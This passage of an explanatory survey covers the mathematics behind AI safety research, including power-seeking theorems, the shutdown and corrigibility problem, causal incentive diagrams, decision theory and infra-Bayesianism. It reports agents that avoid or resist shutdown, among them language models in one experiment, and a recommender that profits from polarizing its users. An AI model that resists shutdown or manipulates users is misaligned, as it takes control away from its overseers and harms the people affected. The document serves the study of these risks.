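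V = max(1 + 0.9γV, 0.8 + γV).

If γ = 0.9, always guarding gives V = 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Working for one step and then guarding gives 1 + 0.81 × 8 = 7.48, so guarding is optimal. If γ = 0.5, working is optimal, with a value of about 1.82 against 1.6 for guarding. The optimal policy switches from working to guarding at γ = 5/7. Above that value, the machine gives up a fifth of its reward per step to stay on, although its reward function has no term for survival.

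In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent has only a belief about the current state, as the delivery drone did. After each action, it applies the transition probabilities to that belief, then updates it on the new observation. The Bellman equation still holds with beliefs in place of states, but even two hidden states give a continuum of beliefs, so exact solutions quickly become computationally demanding.

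### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

The machine's incentive came from one reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state, A, or right to a choice between two final states, B and C. It stays in the final state forever and maximizes its long-run average reward. The rewards at A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. The expected reward at A is 1/2. The larger of the rewards at B and C is below x with probability x², so its density is 2x and its expected value is ∫ 2x² dx from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

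Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ],

where the expectation is over reward functions and R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent has no control over it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, state A has power 1/2 and the fork between B and C has power 2/3.

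The general argument doesn't need uniform rewards. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of A and B gives B the highest reward and makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, four of the six rearrangements favour right. The same argument works whenever the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other.

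Shutdown is usually a terminal state, from which the agent can reach no other state. Turner and colleagues show that policies that maximize average reward therefore tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, including ones unlike the game's score. Turner and Tadepalli proved a stronger bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a toy environment where the earlier theorem guaranteed that half of the rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding the terminal state, they prove that three-quarters do. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death optimal in Pac-Man.

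Seeking power can still be suboptimal for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so very large gains under a few of them can raise it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where this happens.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited because engineers don't draw reward functions at random and training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimality assumption with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose an agent picks A, B or C with probability proportional to the exponential of that option's reward. If A has reward 3 and the others 0, the agent picks A about 91% of the time. If B has reward 3 and the others 0, it picks B or C about 95% of the time.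 This agent often makes mistakes, but the swapping argument still applies.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar suppose that an agent has learned one of the reward functions that fit its training, and then meets a new situation where it can shut down or go to states it has never seen. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can revisit some of the other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. Shutting down can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that of every revisitable state. Swapping its reward with one of theirs would let the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on. If all reward functions that fit training are equally likely, the agent becomes less likely to shut down as the number of revisitable states grows.

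Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticizes the assumption of equal likelihood. The assumption implies that training teaches an agent nothing about states it hasn't visited, so an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal albino ones. Real networks generalize from features that situations share. Gradient descent took even the two-weight network that learned to reach a coin to (0.5, 0.5), rather than to a random zero-loss solution. Another critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), objects that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values tell us little about how that agent will behave.

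These objections show that even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, it does not follow that a particular agent will probably avoid it. They still allow the weaker conclusion that designers who want an agent to accept shutdown have to rely on training to favour an unusual kind of goal. How strongly training favours such goals is an empirical question that counting permutations cannot answer.

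### Utility indifference and the off-switch game

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong named the goal of such designs corrigibility in 2015. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) summarizes their criteria for a corrigible agent. The agent has an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, and no incentive to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. It also builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands.

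Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed, is meant to cancel an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown button. If an agent expects utility 10 when nobody presses the button and 2 when somebody does, adding 8 to its utility when the button is pressed makes it indifferent to the press. But indifference also removes any reason to protect the button, so the agent will cut the button's wire if that saves a cent. It also has no reason to build obedient successors. *Human Control* (2023) models the problem with causal diagrams and counts an agent as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too.

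Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game relies on the agent's uncertainty instead. A robot considers an action that is worth +4 to a human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has expected value 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, and switching itself off has value 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows the true value, the human will allow the action when it is worth +4 and otherwise switch the robot off, so deferring has expected value 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. In general, if U is the action's value to the human, E[max(U, 0)] is never less than the larger of E[U] and 0, so a robot that shares the human's goals never loses by deferring to someone who is always right.

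If the human errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth 2.4 − 4.4e, which still beats acting as long as e is below about 45%. The incentive to defer disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. A robot that is wrongly certain the action is worth +4 expects human oversight only to introduce mistakes, so it acts and causes a loss of 5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that robots with an incorrect model of human rewards can violate each of the criteria for corrigibility. The game therefore gives the least protection when the designers' model of human values is confidently wrong, which is also when a shutdown button is most needed.

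*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general impossibility result. The result covers a class of POMDPs in which the agent can shut down and receive zero reward from then on, or replace its future rewards with a constant more than twice the largest reward otherwise available. If the agent maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward function, no choice of that function can satisfy all the corrigibility criteria across this class.

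### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He proves that the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The proof uses six conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it looks at least one step ahead, and that it is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button.

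Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying on and 6 to being shut down. The probability that its shutdown button is pressed is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The expected utilities of these choices are 8, 9.6 and 6.4, so the agent does best by trying to prevent a press. An agent can also prefer shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, due to Martin and colleagues, whose rewards are all negative except for a zero at shutdown. It shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but useless.

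Thornley shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences will usually have a preference about the button, even if its designer hopes it won't. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it has no preference between 4 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long life to 4 in a short one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6. Thornley also proves that patient agents will sometimes accept a loss now to influence the button later, as the machine that guarded its power supply did.

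Thorstad accepts the mathematics but thinks it leaves out the request to stop. When people ask an agent to stop, they give it evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about human wishes would no longer be indifferent to tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone can train an aversion to tampering that is both strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that an agent needs a specific aversion to tampering only if it is already willing to ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

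The experimental evidence so far is limited. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

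### Giving up completeness

Because a lack of preference is so fragile in agents with complete preferences, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete ones. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has preferences between lives of the same length but never between lives of different lengths. He also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability among outcomes it has no preference between. He then derives neutrality, which means that the agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible length of life and better for some length.

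In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short life (probability 0.9) or 3 in a long one (probability 0.1). If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in either case, but the probabilities are swapped. The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting, so an ordinary maximizer resists. A neutral agent compares lives of the same length, 1 paperclip with 0 and 3 with 2, so it allows shutdown, though its goal remains misaligned. The guarantee holds only when resisting leaves the agent with less of what it wants in a life of a given length.

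To train such agents, Thornley lowers their reward when they repeatedly choose the same length of life and prevents them from observing or remembering earlier choices. This makes the task a POMDP. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but here the agent does best by choosing lengths at random. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained deep reinforcement-learning agents this way in small grid worlds, and that the agents scored nearly optimally on both neutrality and usefulness.

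Thorstad objects to their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with the best policy for the same length of life. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a longer one 100. An agent that picks between them at random and collects every coin it can gets a perfect score, but averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. He compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because, whether or not somebody smashes the windshield, the driver would rather have the money. That reasoning goes wrong because the driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths. This defends the agent's consistency,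 but its users still get fewer coins on average.

### How much reinforcement learning each result needs

| Result | To read it | To extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Expected values, no reinforcement learning | Axiomatic decision theory, sequential choice |
| Power-seeking theorems | Finite MDPs, the Bellman equation, permutations | Average-reward MDPs, state-visit distributions, group actions |
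| Retargetability | Permutations, almost no reinforcement learning | A theory of which policies training produces |
| Off-switch game | Bayes's rule and expected values | Two-player POMDPs |
| Thornley's shutdown theorems | Preference relations, the idea of a trajectory | Decision theory without completeness |
| POST training | MDPs and POMDPs | Policy-gradient methods and experiments |

Turner and colleagues' proofs look harder than the Bellman equation because they write a policy's value as the inner product of two vectors, one listing the reward of each state and the other the discounted number of visits the policy makes to it. Permuting rewards then means permuting the entries of the first vector. Most of these results assume that the agent already knows its environment or has settled beliefs about it, so a reader can leave regret bounds and proofs that learning converges for later. The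 Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto in autumn 2026, covers utility theory, power-seeking and corrigibility in one week and has no formal prerequisites.

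## Causal graphs and game theory in the analysis of incentives

The power-seeking theorems describe what most reward functions have in common, but a designer usually has one system with one objective and wants to know which parts of the world that system would benefit from influencing. Incentive analysis uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to work this out, and adds game theory when several agents act at once.

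### Bayesian networks and interventions

A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables joined by arrows that never form a cycle. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint probability is the product of the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Suppose a kitchen fills with smoke exactly when there is a fire (probability 0.01) or burnt toast (probability 0.1, independent of fire). Smoke tends to set off an alarm and make people cough. The causal graph has the arrows fire → smoke ← toast, smoke → alarm and smoke → coughing. The probability of smoke is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109, so the probability of fire given smoke is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%.

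A rule called d-separation shows which variables must be independent, using only the arrows. A set Z of known variables blocks a path between two others if the path contains either of these patterns:

- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, where B is in Z;
- a collider A → B ← C, where neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z, whatever numbers the tables contain. Somebody who can see the smoke therefore learns nothing more about fire from the alarm. Conditioning on a collider, however, can make independent variables dependent. Fire and burnt toast are independent until somebody sees the smoke, but after that, finding burnt toast cuts the probability of fire from 9% to 1%.

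A network is causal if its arrows also predict the effects of interventions. The intervention do(X = x) deletes X's table, fixes X at x and leaves every other table unchanged. If somebody fills the kitchen with smoke from a smoke machine, the probability of fire stays at 1%, although seeing smoke of unknown origin would raise it to 9%. Two networks can fit the same observations perfectly and still predict different effects of interventions.

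### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal network. The agent chooses the value of a decision node using only the variables with arrows into it, and tries to maximize the expected total of the utility nodes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict what a system trained on a given objective would try to control.

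Their main concept is the instrumental control incentive. Let U be the agent's utility, and let U(X_d) be the utility it would get if X took the value that decision d would have produced, while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d, the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ under every optimal policy. By the graphical criterion, a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

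A recommender that is rewarded for clicks can show a calm feed or an angry one. Neutral users click on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones, while polarized users click on 30% and 80%. All users start neutral, and the angry feed polarizes them. The angry feed then has a click rate of 80%, compared with 50% for the calm feed, so the optimal recommender polarizes its users. If the same angry feed went to users whose opinions had developed under the calm one, its click rate would be only 40%. The difference between 80% and 40% is the incentive to control opinions, and it corresponds to the path feed → opinions → clicks.

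Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The feed still affects the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. In the example, the recommender now compares 50% with 40% and chooses the calm feed. But if neutral users had clicked on 60% of angry posts, it would have chosen the angry feed and polarized them as a side effect, which the criterion doesn't cover.

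Diagrams can also show which facts an optimal decision responds to. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, school quality affects grades, and gender affects nothing else in the diagram. Gender is d-separated from the accuracy of the prediction once the school and the prediction are known, so an optimal predictor can ignore gender. The predictor may still have an incentive to respond to race through the school, even though it never observes race. Designers would want an AI system to have this kind of incentive to respond to a shutdown button.

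In these criteria, a diagram "admits" an incentive if some choice of probabilities and utilities would create it. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but the presence of a path doesn't show whether the real system has the incentive or how strong it is.

The guarantee also depends on the graph being correct. Suppose the recommender's designers forget that they retrain the click model every month on the behaviour of users the feed has already influenced. Their graph then omits a path from feed to opinions to training data to predicted clicks, and it gives false assurance. Everitt and colleagues note that many arrows follow from the designers' choices, such as what the agent observes and what earns reward. The effect of a feed on people's opinions, however, is an empirical question.

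### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Researchers might be able to recover some of the missing graph from the agent itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent adapts well to enough interventions, its behavior determines an approximate causal model of its environment.

In their set-up, an experimenter knows the agent's utility function and applies local interventions, which fix a variable or change its value by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables. The experimenter can also hide some of the agent's observations, and can mix interventions by applying one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent learns which mixture is being used and responds with a policy whose regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, is at most δ.

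For almost all influence diagrams that satisfy two further assumptions, these policies determine a causal model of the variables that influence utility. The error in each conditional probability is at most γ(δ), which grows linearly while δ is small. With zero regret (δ = 0), this bound is zero, and the policies determine the graph and the joint distribution exactly.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose 60% of patients have an infection, and a fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 30% of the others. An agent bets on whether an unseen patient has a fever, and earns 1 if it is right. The experimenter knows none of the three percentages.

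First, the experimenter infects the patient with probability q and otherwise removes any fever. The probability of fever is 0.8q, so an optimal agent bets on fever once 0.8q exceeds 1/2. The experimenter sees the bet switch at q = 0.625 and calculates that the probability of fever with infection is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Next, the experimenter cures any infection with probability q and otherwise induces a fever. The probability of fever is now 1 − 0.7q, so the bet switches at about q = 0.714, and the same reasoning gives a probability of fever without infection of 0.3. Since the two probabilities differ, infection causes fever.

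Finally, the experimenter leaves the patient alone with probability q and otherwise removes any fever. The switch at q = 0.833 shows that 60% of untreated patients have a fever. Solving 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6 gives an infection rate of p = 0.6, which completes the model.

An agent that knew only how often infection and fever occur together could not have made these bets, because the same statistics also fit a network in which fever causes infection. In that network, curing the infection would leave the fever rate at 60% instead of lowering it to 30%, so the right bet after a cure would be different.

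If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.04, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.6 and q = 0.65. The experimenter then learns only that the share of cases in which infection causes fever is somewhere between 77% and 83%. With larger regret, weak causal links disappear from the recovered graph.

The first assumption is that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. A bet on a fever satisfies this, but most robot actions don't. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on them. The second assumption is that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The strongest requirement is that the agent do well under every mixture of local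 interventions on every variable, and no real system has passed such a test.

The theorem shows that the policies contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model, but not how the agent works inside. A table listing the best bet for every mixture would satisfy it, even if nothing in the table looked like a graph. Levine stresses that the method also needs a known utility function, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. If the agent actually earned 2 for a correct bet on fever and 1 for a correct bet against it, it would switch when the probability of fever reached 1/3. The switch at q = 0.625 would then mean that infection causes fever in 53% of cases, not 80%.

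### Agents with many goals

A companion theorem varies the agent's goals instead of using interventions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent in a Markov decision process without a fixed reward. The agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that, for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

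Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with unknown probability P. An experimenter asks it to push the door n times and achieve either "more than r openings" or "at most r openings", and sees which one it pursues. As r increases, an optimal robot switches from the first to the second near the median number of openings. If it switches near 30 when n is 100, P is about 0.3. The general bound on the error of the estimate P̂ is

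|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.09 when n = 101 and 0.009 when n = 10,001. The error falls as 1/√n even for agents that usually fail, as long as their failure rate relative to the best agent stays below a fixed level under 100%. For nearly optimal agents and long goals, the error falls as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0, the permitted error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A capable agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare accidents. The theorem also gives no bound for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could extract a model from such an agent's policy. To open a door on the next step, for example, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not the probability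 that it will.

They tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the harder case where the agent sees only part of the state. The proof of the earlier theorem on interventions assumes exact knowledge of the agent's policy, so Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled actions an experimenter would need.

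### Newcomb's problem

All these methods treat the decision as a separate node that the agent can set freely. This assumption becomes doubtful when the environment contains a prediction of the decision. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a clear one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

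Evidential decision theory conditions on the agent's choice, treating it as evidence about what the boxes contain. Taking one box has expected value 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has expected value 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory models the choice as an intervention, which deletes the arrows into the decision and leaves the probability p that the closed box is full unchanged. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of $1,000,000p. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both, whatever p is.

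Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, intervenes on the output of the agent's decision algorithm. If the prediction came from a slightly unreliable copy of that algorithm, changing the output changes both the choice and the prediction. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

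Evidential and functional decision theory agree here, but they would disagree if the predictor instead read a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other, and was still right 99% of the time. The algorithm's output has no effect on the gene, so functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes.

| How the predictor works | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
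| Runs a copy of the agent's algorithm | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Reads a gene that influences the choice | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |

Defenders of evidential decision theory dispute the theory's entry in the second row. They argue that if the gene affects the choice only through an inclination the agent can notice, then conditioning on that inclination d-separates the choice from the gene. The choice then gives the agent no further evidence about the contents of the closed box, so the agent should take both boxes.

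Near-perfect prediction of an agent's behavior is far-fetched for people but an ordinary possibility for software, because a developer can run a copy of a software agent in a test before deploying it.

The functional calculation depends on an arrow from the algorithm's output to the prediction, and someone has to draw it by hand. No accepted procedure takes the source code of two programs and determines how the output of one would change if the output of the other were different. The answer is easy for an exact copy of the agent, but much less clear for a program that shares half the agent's code or reaches the same answers by another method.

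Interventions on ordinary variables make sense because the other mechanisms can stay as they are. Supposing that an algorithm returned a different output contradicts a mathematical fact, which makes it a counterlogical, so a theory has to specify which other mathematical facts to keep. The probabilities from logical induction don't settle this question, because conditioning on an output the agent almost certainly won't produce means dividing by a probability close to zero, where small errors can change the answer completely.

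### Nash equilibrium and mechanism design

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, each player in a game has goals of its own, and its best choice can depend on what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided players may choose at random.

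Mechanism design is the reverse problem of choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good outcome. Suppose AI agents bid for computing time, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a job is worth 7 to an agent and its best rival bids 5, any bid above 5 wins at a price of 5. If the rival bids 9, the agent can win only by paying 9 for something worth 7. Bidding the true value is never worse than any other bid, so the auctioneer learns what the job is worth. This fails if the agents collude, for example if the rival agrees to bid 0 in exchange for part of the savings.

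According to Everitt and colleagues, the main difficulty in mechanism design is players' private information, whereas the main difficulty in designing a single agent, as in their own field, is the causal relationships in its environment.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Many games have several equilibria, and game theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask, in Levine's summary, whether the owners of agents playing such a game can change the agents' options and incentives so that no owner does worse, without predicting how the agents will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

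Suppose two companies each send a robot to a disputed mining site. Each robot can arrive armed or unarmed, and can claim the site or yield. If both arrive armed or both arrive unarmed, the payoffs depend on who claims the site. If both robots yield, each owner gets 1. If only one claims, its owner gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both claim, they fight, and each owner loses 5 if the robots are armed or 1 if they are unarmed. If only one robot arrives armed, its owner gets 5 and the other loses 6.

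Arriving armed and yielding is always better than arriving unarmed, so robots that try to maximize their owners' payoffs will both come armed. They then face a game with three equilibria. In two of them, one robot claims and the other yields. In the third, each robot claims with probability 1/6, they fight with probability 1/36, and each owner's expected payoff is 0.83.

Sending the robots unarmed makes a fight less harmful, but it can leave their owners worse off. In the random equilibrium, each robot now claims with probability 1/2, so they fight a quarter of the time, and each owner's expected payoff is only 0.5.

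The owners can do better by sending the robots unarmed and instructing them to choose as if a fight still cost 5. These instructions recreate the original game for the robots, so they should make the same choices as before. If they fight, each owner loses 1 instead of 5; otherwise, the payoffs are unchanged. The owners therefore do at least as well whichever equilibrium the robots would have reached, and in the random equilibrium each owner's expected payoff rises from 0.83 to 0.94.

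This argument assumes that the robots play two games with the same structure the same way. It also requires each owner to trust the other's instructions, because a company that secretly arms its robot gains 5. Programs that can read each other's code, like the FairBots, are one way to establish that trust.

Equilibrium predictions also depend on knowing the payoffs. If one owner's payoff from an armed fight is −1 instead of −5, the robots fight one time in 12 in the random equilibrium, three times as often as before. With a safe Pareto improvement, the owners don't have to predict which equilibrium the robots will reach, but they must still know their own payoffs well enough to be sure that no outcome gets worse. Analysts of trained AI agents know less than this, since nobody can simply read a payoff table from a network's weights.

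### How much causality and game theory a newcomer needs

To read work on incentives, newcomers need to understand conditional probability, the two blocking patterns of d-separation, and the difference between observing and intervening. They also need enough game theory to find the equilibria of a two-by-two game, including those in which players randomize. Beginners can build and experiment with influence diagrams in PyCID, an open-source Python library. The Fields Institute course spends a week on multi-agent interactions, including bargaining, commitment and collusion.

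Researchers need structural causal models to extend the causal results. These models replace probability tables with deterministic functions and separate sources of noise, which gives nested counterfactuals like U(X_d) an exact meaning. The "almost all" in the Richens–Everitt theorem depends on the fact that the solutions of a non-trivial polynomial equation occupy zero volume. The theorem about goals also uses temporal logic and binomial distributions. New work in game theory more often requires fixed-point theorems, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist.

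## Measure theory, convexity and learning theory in infra-Bayesianism

The robots at the mining site knew their payoffs, and the delivery drone knew how often its camera was wrong. Most agents have to learn such facts. Learning theory studies how much data this takes and how well the learner does afterwards, but its strongest guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as an attempt to give guarantees without that assumption.

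### PAC learning and VC dimension

Suppose a spam filter has a class H of 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is always right. It sees n labelled emails and picks any rule that fits them all. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of emails fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that at least one bad rule survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn), and this is no more than δ when

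n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 examples are enough. The filter is then probably (with 99% probability) approximately (to within 5%) correct, which gives PAC learning its name.

The formula is useless for an infinite class, so theorists measure such classes by their VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule marks an email as spam if its score is at least some threshold t. One email can get either label, but no threshold marks the lower-scoring of two emails as spam and the higher-scoring one as harmless. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

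Realizability is the assumption that some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. Agnostic learning drops this assumption, and the goal is only to find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the class. The filter can no longer discard a rule after one mistake and has to estimate every rule's error rate, so a standard bound on the number of examples needed for the same 1,000 rules rises from 231 to 9,765.

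### Bandits and regret

An agent's actions often determine what it sees, whereas an email filter's choices don't affect which emails arrive. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent picks one of k "arms" each round and receives a random reward from that arm's unknown distribution. The agent's regret after N rounds is N times the best arm's average reward, minus its own expected total reward.

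The standard algorithm, UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less, and picks the arm with the highest sum. The agent either loses nothing, because the arm is as good as hoped, or learns something about the arm. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, quotes bounds for k arms, N rounds and rewards between −1 and 1. UCB's regret is at most 8√(kN ln N) + 3k, and every algorithm has regret of at least √(kN)/10 in some environment. For ten arms and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 94,000, or 0.09 per round, and the bound per round falls towards zero as N grows.

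The square root appears because it takes about N pulls to tell apart two arms whose averages differ by 1/√N. The agent picks the worse arm in many of those pulls, so it loses about √N in total.

### Why realizability fails inside the world

These bounds for UCB assume that each arm's distribution never changes. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that such assumptions are unrealistic for agents in the physical world. An exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and the world is far more computationally complex than the agent. The world also contains the agent, and may contain other agents that are more complex than it.

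Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time, but the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses, a surplus of 10 heads or 10 tails is unremarkable, but it gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, for a false hypothesis. If the surplus is heads, the Bayesian will pay almost 0.75 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, which is worth only 0.5. More data doesn't help, because the typical surplus keeps growing.

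The problem is worse when the environment contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe the grain of truth problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may be too complex to belong to H. If either player uses such a strategy, the other's assumption is false. Finding a natural, general class that contains a strategy that does well against all its members is still an open problem.

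Agnostic guarantees are much harder to get for agents than for spam filters. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, so they change the definition of a hypothesis.

### Sets of distributions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel (who writes as Diffractor) give the example "every other bit is a 0", which constrains half of the bits in a sequence and allows anything in the other half. Such a hypothesis is a credal set, a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members.

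The agent judges a choice by its worst expected value over the set K, known as the lower expectation:

E_K[f] = min over P in K of E_P[f].

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 on heads has expected value p − 0.5, which is −0.1 in the worst case. The same bet on tails has expected value 0.5 − p, which is −0.2 in the worst case. Declining is worth 0, so an agent that maximizes worst-case expected value declines each bet. A Bayesian whose average estimate of p is 0.55 values the first bet at +0.05 and takes it.

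Taking both bets costs 1 and pays 1 for certain, so the pair is worth 0, more than the −0.3 obtained by adding the separate values. Lower expectations are always superadditive in this way:

E_K[f + g] ≥ E_K[f] + E_K[g].

The worst-case expected value of f + g is at least the sum of the worst-case expected values of f and g, because the distribution that is worst for the sum still gives each function at least its own minimum. For a Bayesian, who uses a single distribution, the two are equal.

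The calculation needed only the endpoints 0.4 and 0.7. An expected value is linear in the distribution, so it reaches its minimum over a credal set at an extreme point, one that isn't a mixture of other members. If a credal set is a polygon with five corners, the lower expectation is the smallest of the expected values at those corners. For the same reason, adding all mixtures of a set's members never changes a lower expectation, so requiring convexity loses no generality.

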